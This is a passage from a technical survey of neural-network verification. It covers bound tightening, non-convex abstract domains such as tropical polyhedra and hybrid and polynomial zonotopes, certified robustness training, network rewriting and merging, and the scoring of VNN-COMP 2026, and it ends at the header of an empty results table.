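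- Complete clipping keeps the exact constraint and uses it to tighten the neurons' bounds one at a time. With a single constraint, this is a problem in one multiplier. The bound as a function of the multiplier consists of straight pieces that meet where one of the coefficients changes sign, so sorting these points gives the exact optimum. With several constraints, the procedure adjusts one multiplier after another.

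Neuron splits provide constraints for clipping too. If a subproblem requires a ≥ 0, the linear upper bound on a must also be at least 0, which is a linear constraint on the inputs.

The next table shows results with input splits. The benchmark lsnc concerns the stability of neural controllers, and nn4sys contains networks used in computer systems. Times are totals over all proved properties.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
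|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million subproblems, 115 s | 92.4 million, 99 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 3.1 million, 151 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.7 million, 1,194 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always needed the fewest subproblems, but it was the fastest only on lsnc. The number of proved properties hardly changed, rising from 138 to 139 on ACAS Xu and staying the same on the other two benchmarks. Clipping made a larger difference on harder control problems. On the larger of two simulated quadrotor tasks, complete clipping finished in 29 hours after 1.47 billion subproblems, while the other two versions reached the three-day limit.

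When the verifier splits on neurons, using clipping and BICCOS cuts together proves more properties than using either alone. Each table entry is the number of properties proved, and the last column gives an upper limit on that number.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | β-CROWN, clipping | BICCOS | BICCOS, clipping | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
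| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 126 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 | 140 | 138 | 144 | 157 |

Cuts contributed most on oval22. BICCOS and GCP-CROWN, which gets its cuts from a mixed-integer solver, both proved 25 properties there, but BICCOS took 32 seconds on average and GCP-CROWN took 64. On the larger CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, clipping added more than cuts. Zhou and colleagues ran all these versions on the same hardware, so this is better evidence than most comparisons between verifiers.

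### Fewer parts, more work per part

Mao and colleagues analyze theoretically how many subproblems stronger relaxations can eliminate. They define partition complexity as the largest number of final subproblems that any order of splitting can produce when computing the exact range of the output. They prove that the layerwise hull never has a higher partition complexity than a relaxation that treats each neuron separately.

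The proof depends on when each method can stop splitting. A single-neuron analysis, as the paper defines it, stops only when every neuron is stable. The layerwise hull is exact as soon as the reachable set is convex after every layer, which always holds when every neuron is stable and sometimes holds after fewer splits. In the second example network, splitting on the neurons with pre-activations u1 − 1 and u2 − 1 gives three parts, because u1 and u2 cannot both exceed 1. In two of the parts, the reachable values of u form a segment. In the third, where u1 and u2 are both at most 1, they fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The neurons with pre-activations a1 and a2 are still unstable there, but the hull is exact because the triangle is convex. The hull therefore needs only three parts, while path enumeration needed six.

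The difference can be exponential: for the maximum of d inputs, the layerwise hull gives the exact range without any split, while the single-neuron analysis needs 2^(d−1) parts. This example is less impressive than it looks, because the definition counts the worst order of splitting and does not let the single-neuron analysis stop early. A real verifier stops when its bound is good enough. As shown above, a verifier using the single-neuron analysis can then prove that the maximum is at most 1 with only d parts if it splits the last neuron first. The general result still holds with early stopping: for the same sequence of splits, a tighter relaxation finishes every subproblem that a looser one finishes.

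Reducing the number of subproblems saves time only if the time spent on each one doesn't grow by as large a factor. On the lsnc benchmark, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of 27, but each took about 20 times as long, so the total time fell by only a quarter. On nn4sys, it halved the number of subproblems, but each took almost four times as long, and the total time rose by 80%. The layerwise hull is a far more extreme case of this tradeoff. For the maximum function, the number of inequalities grows only linearly with d, but computing a hull can take exponential time in general, and Mao and colleagues leave a practical algorithm to future work.

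They suggest bounding subproblems with efficient multi-neuron relaxations, and state that all existing branch-and-bound methods use single-neuron ones. They overlook MN-BaB, which they cite, and the cuts in GCP-CROWN. Experience so far favours a compromise in which the verifier computes the computationally intensive inequalities once, before the first split. Shmuel and Katz did this in Marabou, and it is consistent with what Ferrari and colleagues found.

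Splitting achieves little if the initial bounds are very loose. Chiu and colleagues observe that splits, cuts and clipping all become less effective as the permitted change grows, because the number of unstable neurons rises quickly and each relaxation gets looser. In the earlier ConvLarge results, for example, adding splits to α-CROWN helped far less than replacing its bounds with tighter ones.

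## Non-convex domains that represent unions in one element

AI2 lists the members of a union, so it soon reaches its limit on their number. Some domains can represent many cases in a single element. Tropical polyhedra change the arithmetic so that a ReLU becomes a linear function. Hybrid zonotopes add noise symbols that can only be −1 or 1, and polynomial zonotopes allow curved sides. All three can exclude points that any convex set covering the same cases must include, but they postpone the combinatorial work to a later step.

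### Tropical polyhedra

Tropical arithmetic replaces addition with the maximum and multiplication with addition. An affine function of x1 and x2 then has the form max(p1 + x1, p2 + x2, r), so ReLU(x) = max(0, x) is affine. Most ordinary weighted sums are not affine in this arithmetic, because 2·x is the square of x and x1 − x2 is a quotient.

Goubault and colleagues use this arithmetic to analyse ReLU networks. A tropical polyhedron is the set of solutions to finitely many inequalities of the form

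max(p1 + x1, …, pn + xn, r) ≤ max(q1 + x1, …, qn + xn, s),

where a coefficient of −∞ removes a term. The inequality holds if every term on the left is at most as large as some term on the right. Each way of pairing the terms gives bounds on single variables and on differences, which define a zone. A tropical polyhedron is therefore a union of zones. For example, y ≤ max(0, x) means that y ≤ 0 or y ≤ x, and k inequalities of this kind can describe up to 2^k zones.

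A bounded tropical polyhedron also has a description by extreme points v1, …, vp. It contains all points

max(λ1 + v1, …, λp + vp), with every λi ≤ 0 and at least one λi = 0,

where the maximum applies to each coordinate separately. The graph of ReLU on [−1, 1] has just two extreme points, (−1, 0) and (1, 1). If λ1 = 0 and λ2 rises from −2 to 0, the formula gives (λ2 + 1, max(0, λ2 + 1)), which traces the whole graph.

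To apply a ReLU to a set, the analyser applies it to the extreme points, without guards or a join. This is exact because taking the maximum with 0 before or after combining the points gives the same result when the largest λi is 0.

The affine step loses precision instead. Goubault and colleagues enclose the graph of each affine layer in the smallest zone. For m inputs and n outputs, this zone can be described by either m + n + 1 extreme points or m + n + 1 inequalities. In two dimensions, the sides of a zone are horizontal, vertical or of slope 1. The line y = x therefore fits exactly, y = 2·x fits loosely, and the smallest zone around y = −x on an interval is a full square.

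### One analysis for many queries

An example by Goubault and colleagues contains the neuron y1 = ReLU(x1 − x2 − 1), with both inputs in [−1, 1]. The task is to prove that y1 ≤ 0.5 whenever x1 is between −0.25 and 0.25.

1. The pre-activation h1 = x1 − x2 − 1 lies between x1 − 2 and x1. The pairs (x1, h1) fill a parallelogram that happens to be a zone, so the affine step is exact for them. Its tropical extreme points are (−1, −3), (1, −1) and (1, 1).
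2. Applying the ReLU to the second coordinate gives (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1).
3. These points describe the set 0 ≤ y1 ≤ max(0, x1), which is a segment for negative x1 and a triangle for positive x1.

For x1 up to 0.25, this set gives the exact bound y1 ≤ 0.25. The ordinary convex hull is the triangle with corners at the three points in step 2. Its upper side is y1 = (x1 + 1)/2, which reaches 0.625 at x1 = 0.25, so the hull cannot prove the property.

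Goubault and colleagues conclude that no convex abstraction can prove this property, but that holds only if the analyser computes the abstraction once, for the whole square. If it reruns the analysis with x1 restricted to [−0.25, 0.25], interval arithmetic alone puts h1 in [−2.25, 0.25] and gives y1 ≤ 0.25. The advantage of the tropical set is that one analysis can answer this question for every range of x1.

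The prototype does not yet exploit this advantage. It encloses the final tropical polyhedron in a zone before checking a property, and this zone still allows y1 = 1 at x1 = 0.25. Because zones bound differences between variables, the prototype can prove that y1 never exceeds the second output, y2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1). Checking a general linear property on the tropical set itself is a non-convex problem, and Goubault and colleagues leave its mixed-integer encoding to future work. The query above is simpler to solve because the limits on x1 are tropical inequalities. The analyser can add them and compute the new extreme points, where the largest y1 is 0.25.

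### The cost of using both descriptions

Intersecting two tropical polyhedra is easy when they are described by inequalities, while removing variables is easy when they are described by extreme points. Analysing a network with several layers requires both operations, because the analyser intersects the sets of successive layers and then removes the variables for the hidden neurons. Converting between the two descriptions can take exponential time. The table shows some of Goubault and colleagues' timings.

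| Network | Neurons, including inputs and outputs | Extreme points only | Both descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 4 | 0.006 s | 1.8 s |
| Quadcopter controller | 69 | 0.2 s | 470 s |
| TORA controller (an oscillator) | 105 | 0.75 s | 815 s |
| Network with five hidden layers | 59 | 0.2 s | 1,682 s |
| Two car controllers | 506 each | 89 s and 105 s | none reported |

Part of the speed gap comes from the implementations, since the faster version is a C++ program and the slower one uses an interpreted library with exact fractions. On the network with five hidden layers, the faster version also skips the intersections between layers, so it doesn't perform the same analysis.

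The affine steps can lose a lot of precision even in tiny networks. On a test network with eight outputs, the analysis found the exact range of four. Of the others, it gave ReLU(2·x1) an upper bound of 4 and another output an upper bound of 6, when the exact bound for both is 2. Splitting the inputs reduces this loss. In the example above, the tropical set for (y1, y2) has 2.5 times the area of the exact set. Splitting the range of x1 in half reduces this factor to 1.5, and splitting further reduces it to 1.25.

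The first example network shows the same weakness. The function max(x1, x2) is tropically linear, so the domain would represent it exactly if the network computed it with a max-pooling step. But the network uses a subtraction and an addition, and the zones lose the relation between them, so the upper bound is 2, as with boxes. Goubault and colleagues also describe a version based on octagons, which also track sums. It keeps the inequality c + b ≤ 1 and gives the exact bound of 1.

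In the second example network, the first layer's ReLUs cause the same imprecision as in a convex analysis. The reachable values of u include (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Lowering the last two points by 1 and taking the maximum of all three in each coordinate gives (1, 1). Every tropical polyhedron that contains the reachable values therefore also contains (1, 1), where f = 0, as does every convex set that contains them.

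### Hybrid zonotopes

A hybrid zonotope has the affine forms of a zonotope, but some of its noise symbols are binary (either −1 or 1), and linear equations may relate the symbols. Fixing the binary symbols leaves a zonotope with linear constraints, so k binary symbols can represent up to 2^k convex pieces. Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023) prove in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* that a network with N ReLUs needs only N binary symbols, 4·N continuous ones and 3·N equations.

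The construction for one ReLU on [−k, k] uses three copies of a parallelogram. The first has corners (−k, 0), (0, 0), (k, k) and (0, k). The second touches the first along the side from (−k, 0) to (0, 0), which is the inactive branch of the ReLU. The third touches the first along the side from (0, 0) to (k, k), which is the active branch. A binary symbol selects the second or third copy, and intersecting that copy with the first gives the corresponding branch. Together, the symbol's two values give exactly the graph of the ReLU.

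Both the affine steps and the ReLUs are therefore exact, and the description grows only linearly with the network. But finding a bound, or checking whether one set contains another, requires solving a mixed-integer program. Chung and Kousik (2025) note in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* that checking whether a hybrid zonotope is empty is NP-complete. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), which describes a verifier that includes this domain, likewise concludes that the approach transfers the complexity to a mixed-integer solver.

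Most combinations of the binary symbols may be impossible. Ortiz and colleagues trained a network with 40 ReLUs to approximate cos(x1) + sin(x2), and only 829 of its 2^40 (about 10^12) combinations satisfy the equations. The compact description does not list the valid combinations, so the solver still has to search for them. Ortiz and colleagues' image classifier, which tells the digit 1 from the digit 7, has only ten ReLUs.

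A hybrid zonotope offers little over the usual mixed-integer encoding for a single query, but it gives the analyser a set that can be reused. Ortiz and colleagues build the set of all input-output pairs once and intersect it with each new input set. They also chain the set across time steps when a network controls a physical system. For a controller with 12 ReLUs, five time steps required 60 binary symbols, but only eight combinations of their values were possible.

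Chung and Kousik use the same representation to train networks whose outputs must avoid a forbidden region. They compute the smallest factor by which the input set must be scaled for its image to touch that region. A factor above 1 proves that the network is safe, and training uses a factor below 1 as a measure of how far the network is from being safe. They report that this works for networks with up to 240 neurons.

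### Limiting the binary symbols

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, limit the number of binary symbols to control the amount of computation. They rank the unstable neurons across all layers and time steps by the area of their triangle relaxations, then keep the exact graphs of the neurons with the largest areas and relax the rest. Raising the limit never makes the computed set larger, and the set is exact once every unstable neuron has a binary symbol.

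In the second example network, the neurons with pre-activations a1 and a2 have triangles of area 3, while the other four have triangles of area 0.5. With a limit of two binary symbols, the rule keeps a1 and a2 exact, and the analysis finds the exact range [1, 2]. With a limit of one, the lower bound drops to 0. A limit of 64 allows up to 2^64 pieces, although a solver may have to search through many of them.

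The method also requires an interval for each pre-activation. Finding the exact intervals would require solving two mixed-integer programs per neuron, so Zhang and Xu use CROWN. Looser intervals do not make the exact version less precise, because each ReLU graph remains exact on a wider interval. They can only add unnecessary binary symbols. The example showing how the limit affects precision uses a recurrent network with ten hidden neurons, so it provides little evidence of how the method scales.

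### Polynomial zonotopes

Polynomial zonotopes also allow products and powers of noise symbols, such as ε1·ε2 or ε1². Their sides can curve, so they can follow a bend without separate cases. Affine steps remain exact. For an unstable ReLU, Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, use a quadratic function plus an interval that covers the error. One of their choices is

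g(x) = u·(x − l)²/(u − l)²,

which is flat at l and equals u at u. For l = −1 and u = 1, this is (x + 1)²/4, and the ReLU lies between g(x) − 0.25 and g(x). This band is half as high as the DeepZ parallelogram.

In the first example network, the result is

f = x2 + (x1 − x2 + 1)²/4 + e, with −0.25 ≤ e ≤ 0.

The largest value of this expression is 1.25, which is better than the 1.5 from DeepZ. But finding the exact range of a polynomial is too slow to do for every neuron, so Kochdumper and colleagues bound each term separately. Written in noise symbols, the expression is

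f = 0.75 + 0.25·ε1 + 0.25·ε2 + 0.0625·ε1² + 0.0625·ε2² − 0.125·ε1·ε2 + e.

Adding the largest value of each term gives 1.5 again. The set is tighter than the zonotope, but the computed upper bound is the same.

In the second example network, the curved set excludes the point (1, 1), which every convex set containing the reachable values must include. However, it still contains a point close to (1, 1). At the input (−1, 0), both pre-activations are 0.5 and the quadratic gives u = (0.98, 0.98), where f = 0.04. The lower bound therefore cannot exceed 0.04, while the true minimum is 1.

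The number of terms also grows quickly. If a polynomial has 10 terms besides its constant, applying a quadratic function gives up to 65 terms, and applying a second gives up to 2,210. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore simplify the set between layers or use linear approximations in later ones. *Exponent Relaxation of Polynomial Zonotopes and Its Applications* (Ladner and Althoff, 2024) simplifies the sets by changing the exponents and covering the resulting error.

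On ACAS Xu, Kochdumper and colleagues used quadratic functions only in the first two layers and split the input set when necessary. Their method took between 0.16 and 0.43 seconds on each of the five cases they list, and the verifier nnenum was faster on four of them. Their main application is systems controlled by networks, where the analyser must propagate a set through many control steps. For a unicycle controller with 500 neurons, their method took 3 seconds, compared with 93 for JuliaReach and 526 for Sherlock. The times for the other two tools come from an earlier paper, so the hardware may differ.

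*Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes* (2025) combines polynomial terms with binary symbols, so one element can represent a union of curved pieces. Hybrid zonotopes are the special case without products or higher powers.

### Uncertain weights

Polynomial terms are especially useful when the weights are uncertain too, because a layer then multiplies one uncertain quantity by another. *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues, 2026) analyses networks built as analogue circuits, in which small manufacturing differences change the weights. It models each weight as a cubic polynomial in two shared transistor parameters, plus a term for the remaining variation. The parameters appear as noise symbols, so the analysis tracks how all the weights vary together.

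For a convolutional MNIST network, the analysis took 3.4 seconds per image, while 1,000 circuit simulations took more than 23 hours. Fitting the model took another 12 minutes, but the fit can be reused for every network built from the same circuit. On average, the computed sets contained between 97.8% and 99.5% of the simulated outputs, so the proofs apply to the fitted model and the chosen parameter ranges, not to every circuit. Fewer images can be verified as the ranges grow. The convolutional network classified 93% of 100 test images correctly without variation, but the verified accuracy was 81% for parameters within one standard deviation and 28% within three.

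### Polynomial bounds in back-substitution

*Abstract Interpretation of ReLU Neural Networks with Optimizable Polynomial Relaxations* (Kern and Sinz, 2024) uses polynomials in bound propagation. The method takes a polynomial with any coefficients and shifts it up until it lies above the ReLU on the whole interval, or down until it lies below. The resulting bound is sound for any coefficients, so gradient steps can tune them as α-CROWN tunes slopes. The paper's verifier, PolyCROWN, uses polynomials only for the first hidden layer and linear bounds to substitute back through the later layers.

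For the first example network, the best quadratic upper bound is ReLU(a) ≤ a²/2 + a/2 + 1/8, which gives f ≤ 1.125 if the analyser finds the exact maximum of the resulting polynomial. But PolyCROWN also bounds polynomials term by term, and then no quadratic gives a bound on f below 1.5. For an upper bound q·a² + s·a + r, adding the largest value of each term gives at least 1 + q + r. The quadratic must be at least 1 at a = 1 and at least 0 at a = −1, and adding these conditions gives q + r ≥ 1/2.

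Polynomials can still help on larger networks. Kern and Sinz tested them against adversarial patches, where an attacker may change only a small part of an image. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they obtained tighter bounds and verified more cases than other bound-propagation methods.

Patches suit the method because few inputs vary, and a polynomial of degree k in m varying inputs can have on the order of m^k terms. In an appendix, Kern and Sinz report that one pass of PolyCROWN was faster than one pass of α-CROWN when no more than 19 to 30 pixels varied, depending on the network. A PolyCROWN pass took between 0.07 and 0.39 seconds with 50 varying pixels, and between 19 and 47 seconds with 500. A full MNIST image has 784 pixels.

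## Changing the network so that fewer conditionals stay undecided

The analyses so far take the network as given and look for better ways to follow its branches, but an analyst who controls the network can also change it. Training can favour weights that leave fewer neurons unstable, though the resulting function is different and usually less accurate. Rewriting the network can make it easier to bound without changing its function. Merging neurons produces a smaller network whose outputs enclose those of the original.

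### A penalty on unstable neurons

For an unstable neuron, the product u·l of its two bounds is negative. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, add a penalty to the training loss for each neuron:

−tanh(1 + u·l).

The loss term is close to −1 for a clearly stable neuron and close to 1 for a clearly unstable one. It is smooth, so gradient descent can reduce it. The bounds come from interval arithmetic.

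The penalty mainly affects neurons that are already close to stable. In the first example network, the pre-activation a has u·l = −1, where the penalty is steepest. In the second, a1 has u·l = −6, where the slope is more than 5,000 times smaller.

Xiao and colleagues verified their networks with a mixed-integer solver. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, a strong penalty cut the number of unstable neurons to 16% of the original number and made verification 65 times as fast. Accuracy on unmodified images fell by one percentage point. Weaker penalties, which reduced accuracy by less than half a point, made verification 4 to 13 times as fast.

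Sparse weights helped even more. For a network trained only to withstand attacks, the solver proved 19 of the first 100 images robust, given an hour per image. Xiao and colleagues then added a term that pushes weights towards 0 during training, and removed the smallest weights afterwards. The solver proved 89% of the full test set robust, given two minutes per image. Replacing rarely switching ReLUs with 0 or a linear function raised this to 92%, and the stability penalty raised it to 94%.

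The penalty reduced accuracy more on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255. The share of images proved robust rose from 7% to 20%, but accuracy fell from 51% to 40% on unmodified images and from 31% to 27% under attack. The new network is less robust against attacks than the old one, but the solver proves more images robust because it finishes more of them within the time limit.

### Interval bounds as a training loss

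Training with interval bound propagation (IBP) improves the final bound directly. For each training image, it carries a box through the network by interval arithmetic, storing a centre c and a vector r of half-widths. An affine layer turns these into W·c + b and |W|·r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. At the output, the boxes give a lower bound zᵢ on the correct label's lead over each rival label i, and the loss is

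log(1 + exp(−z1) + exp(−z2) + …).

This is the usual cross-entropy loss for classifiers, with the true leads replaced by the worst leads that the boxes allow. It is therefore an upper bound on the loss at every image in the input box. Since |W| widens the boxes, training shrinks large weights, which also limits what the network can learn. Training usually starts with the ordinary loss and a tiny box, then increases the box size and the interval loss's share of the total loss.

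The opposite approach trains on the worst image that an attack can find. Attacks can miss worse images, so the loss on that image is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The resulting networks are more accurate but very hard to verify. For five such networks, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, could not verify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

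The best current methods combine the two approaches:

- SABR finds a damaging image with an attack and propagates a small box around it, instead of the whole permitted box.
- MTL-IBP uses the weighted sum α·(interval loss) + (1 − α)·(attack loss).
- AD-CERT, the method that Melis and colleagues introduce, replaces the attack loss in this sum. It trains the network to give an attacked image the same label probabilities that an attack-trained teacher network gives the original image.

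None of these losses is a sound bound on the worst case, but the proofs are still valid because a sound verifier checks the trained network.

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned the main methods with an automated search. The first four rows of the table show their results for each method at the listed setting with the highest verified accuracy. The last row shows results from Melis and colleagues. CROWN-IBP computes the hidden neurons' bounds with intervals and the output bounds with CROWN. Each entry gives accuracy on unmodified images, then verified accuracy, in per cent.

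| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3 / 60.9 | 52.5 / 34.4 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| SABR | 80.2 / 64.4 | 54.9 / 35.0 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |

Melis and colleagues report the best verified accuracy on TinyImageNet, but they compare against an older MTL-IBP result of 27.7%. The retuned version of MTL-IBP beats AD-CERT by 2.5 points. The figures from Kaulen and colleagues are somewhat optimistic, because they followed the field's habit of tuning on the test images. When they tuned on separate images for CIFAR-10, the results were almost always worse.

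At 8/255, the methods hardly differ in verified accuracy, and progress has been slow. Xiao and colleagues list a 2018 result by Mirman and colleagues of 54.2% accuracy and 35.2% verified accuracy, though it was measured on only 500 images and for a slightly smaller change to the input. A network called SortNet reaches 40.4% verified accuracy, but it does not use ReLUs.

The loss of accuracy is also largest at 8/255. The teacher for AD-CERT classifies 73.6% of unmodified images correctly, while the network trained from it classifies only 53.7% correctly. In return, the verifier can prove nearly all of the robustness that remains. Attacks fail on 36.7% of images, and the verifier proves robustness on 35.8%.

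Even after training, some images can be verified only with case splits when the permitted change is small. For the original MTL-IBP network at 2/255, verification without splits proved 51.4% of images, and complete verification proved 63.2%. At 8/255 the figures were 34.6% and 35.4%.

### Why tighter bounds trained worse networks

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that training with tighter bounds gave worse results than training with intervals, even though intervals are the loosest bounds in common use. They trained the same MNIST network with different relaxations and measured how many images each relaxation could then prove robust to changes of up to 0.3. The tightness score measures how much each relaxation proves on a normally trained network across a range of permitted changes.

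| Relaxation used in training | Tightness score | Proved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Symbolic intervals | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN with interval bounds inside | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN / DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The optimisation must explain the worse results, at least for symbolic intervals. They are strictly tighter than plain intervals, so on any given network they verify every image that plain intervals verify. If training always found the best weights, symbolic intervals could not do worse. Suitable networks exist even for plain intervals. Jovanović and colleagues cite a theorem that networks verifiable with IBP can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy.

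Jovanović and colleagues identify two obstacles. The first is that some relaxations make the loss jump. Suppose training can adjust a constant t in the first example network, so that a = x1 − x2 + t. DeepPoly uses the lower bound c ≥ 0 when t is at most 0 and c ≥ a when t is positive. As t becomes positive, the lower bound on c drops from 0 to almost −1. The gradient just before the jump doesn't reflect it, so a training step can cross it and make the loss much worse. With symbolic intervals, the bounds jump when a neuron becomes stable. When t is just below 1, the upper bound on f is almost 3, but at t = 1 the neuron passes on its expression, x2 cancels, and the bound is 2.

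The other obstacle is sensitivity, meaning that the slope of the loss changes quickly as the weights change. DeepZ's loss has no jumps, but its bounds contain products and quotients of earlier bounds. In the example, its lower bound on c is (t² − 1)/2, while the interval bound stays at 0 for all t between −1 and 1. Such terms compound over many layers, so the gradient approximates the change in loss well only for very small steps. Jovanović and colleagues also tried to modify the relaxations, but improving one property often made another worse.

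Later work has qualified the paradox. Melis and colleagues cite a finding that training with IBP, unlike training without it, makes the interval bounds tighter on the finished network. A relaxation's tightness on a normally trained network is therefore a poor guide to its value in training. With careful tuning, some extra tightness can help. In Kaulen and colleagues' results, CROWN-IBP beats IBP at 2/255 by about five points in verified accuracy and seven in ordinary accuracy. Its loss mixes CROWN and interval bounds. The best settings at 2/255 kept a substantial share of CROWN until the end of training, but at 8/255 that share had to fall almost to 0.

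Mao and colleagues suggest training with multi-neuron relaxations because these can bound more functions exactly. The paradox is a reason for caution, since a relaxation that could in principle support better networks may still make them harder to find.

### Rewriting the network without changing its function

Two networks that compute the same function can have different bounds. Mao and colleagues give the example ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0. For x between −1 and 1, the triangle relaxation treats the two neurons separately and gives the range [−0.5, 0.5]. Replacing the duplicates with one neuron of weight 1 − 1 = 0 gives the exact answer.

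Rewriting the network cannot always give exact bounds if the analysis relaxes one neuron at a time. The theorem by Baader and colleagues described earlier shows that no ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs gets exact bounds from the triangle relaxation. By contrast, Mao and colleagues prove that for every network f and convex polytope X of inputs, some network g computes the same function as f on X and gets exact bounds from the layerwise hull.

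The proof adds a clipping step to the end of f. If m and M are the exact minimum and maximum of f on X, the new output is

g = m + ReLU(f − m) − ReLU(f − M).

For every input in X, the first ReLU equals f − m and the second equals 0, so g = f. Even if the relaxation allows values of f outside [m, M], the two pre-activations differ by M − m. A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers or reverses their order, so the difference between the two outputs lies between 0 and M − m. These bounds are linear, so they still hold after the analyser takes the convex hull, and g stays in [m, M]. In the second example network, the layerwise hull allows f to be as low as 0, but clipping with m = 1 and M = 2 gives the exact range [1, 2].

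The construction does not work as a verification method because it needs the exact bounds that the analysis is meant to find. Clipping at a sound but loose bound gains nothing, and clipping at an incorrect one changes the function. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is impractical, but use it to show that every continuous piecewise linear function can be represented by a network that the layerwise hull bounds exactly on X.

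They contrast this with single-neuron relaxations, for which they call such a rewriting impossible. For a single fixed X, however, even boxes are enough if the clipping happens in two steps:

g = M − ReLU(M − m − ReLU(f − m)).

The inner ReLU is at least 0, so the outer one is at most M − m and g is at least m. The outer ReLU is also at least 0, so g is at most M. Interval arithmetic alone therefore gives the exact range [0, 1] for the maximum of two inputs on [0, 1]².

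The theorem by Baader and colleagues can therefore hold only if it requires one network to give exact bounds on every input box. The clipped network does not do this with box analysis, which still gives an upper bound of 1 on [0, 0.5]², where the exact maximum is 0.5. The layerwise hull does give exact bounds on every input box for the original first example network, because that network has one hidden layer and an affine output. The layerwise hull therefore has an advantage for the maximum function, but the clipping theorem does not prove it.

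### Merging neurons into a smaller network

Duplicate neurons can share one neuron without any loss. Merging neurons that differ requires some allowance for the difference. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2020), in *Abstract Neural Networks*, generalise a method by Prabhakar and colleagues that uses intervals as weights:

1. Divide the neurons of each hidden layer into groups, and replace each group with one neuron.
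2. For each incoming connection, use the smallest interval that contains the weights of all the group's members.
3. Do the same for each outgoing connection, then multiply by the number of members, since one neuron now stands for all of them.

The output of the merged network is the set of results that weights in these intervals can produce. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) becomes 2·ReLU(w·x) with w between −1 and 1. At x = 1, the original network outputs 1, and the merged network outputs everything from 0 to 2, including 1 when w = 0.5. For ReLU networks, the merged output always contains the original output, but this fails for some other activation functions.

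Merging neurons can lose a lot of precision. In the second example network, merging u1 and u2 leaves five ReLUs instead of six. The merged neuron ranges from 0 to 2, and its outgoing weights have size up to 2, so two of the four neurons in the next layer can reach 3 and the other two can reach 1. The range of f grows to [0, 8], compared with [0, 4] from boxes on the original network and an exact range of [1, 2].

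Sotoudeh and Thakur also allow octagons and polyhedra of weights, which record how the weights vary together. In this example, an octagon records that the merged neuron's weights towards u1 − 1 and u2 − 1 add up to 2. This lowers the upper bound to 4 but leaves the lower bound at 0. Their paper is theoretical, with no experiments. Merging should lose the least precision when the neurons in a group have similar weights, because the intervals are then narrow.

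*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2020) merges neurons but keeps ordinary weights instead of interval weights. To prove an upper bound on the output, it first splits neurons so that raising any one of them can only raise the output or only lower it. When it merges neurons that raise the output, the new neuron gets the largest of the incoming weights and the sum of the outgoing ones. Its inputs come from earlier ReLUs and are never negative, so its value is at least as large as that of every neuron it replaces, and merging cannot lower the output. Any verifier can analyse the resulting network, and an upper bound proved for it also holds for the original.

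If the verifier instead finds a violating input, the method runs the original network on that input. If the original network also violates the property, the input is a real counterexample. Otherwise the merging was too coarse, so the method uses the input to decide which merges to undo and tries again. Elboher and colleagues added this loop to Marabou and reported a significant improvement in its performance. The gain depends on finding a proof while the network is still small. In the worst case, the loop undoes every merge and verifies the full network after all the failed attempts.

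## Benchmark results and the soundness of the tools

Most of the comparisons so far come from people who built one of the tools they compared. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run many verifiers on the same problems every year since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results of the latest edition, from July 2026, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

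### How the competition works

Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The verifier can report that the property holds, return an input that violates it, or give up. The regular track had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks. The time limits in a benchmark normally add up to no more than six hours, which allows 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu instance. Each team chooses one of three cloud machines that cost the same to rent, two with a GPU and one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU.

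A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and giving up scores 0. Speed doesn't matter as long as the tool answers within the time limit. On each benchmark the best tool gets a score of 100 and the others are scored in proportion to it, so the maximum total is 2,400.

For most instances, nobody knows the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the submitted counterexample. If the output violates the property, the tool that reported a proof was wrong; otherwise, the tool that reported the violation was wrong. The organisers do not check proofs, so a tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

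### Results by tool

The table leaves out Agate, an early prototype that scored 0 after a bug corrupted its counterexamples. A penalty can mean either a false proof or an invalid counterexample.

| Tool | Bounds and case splits | Proved | Refuted | Penalties | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
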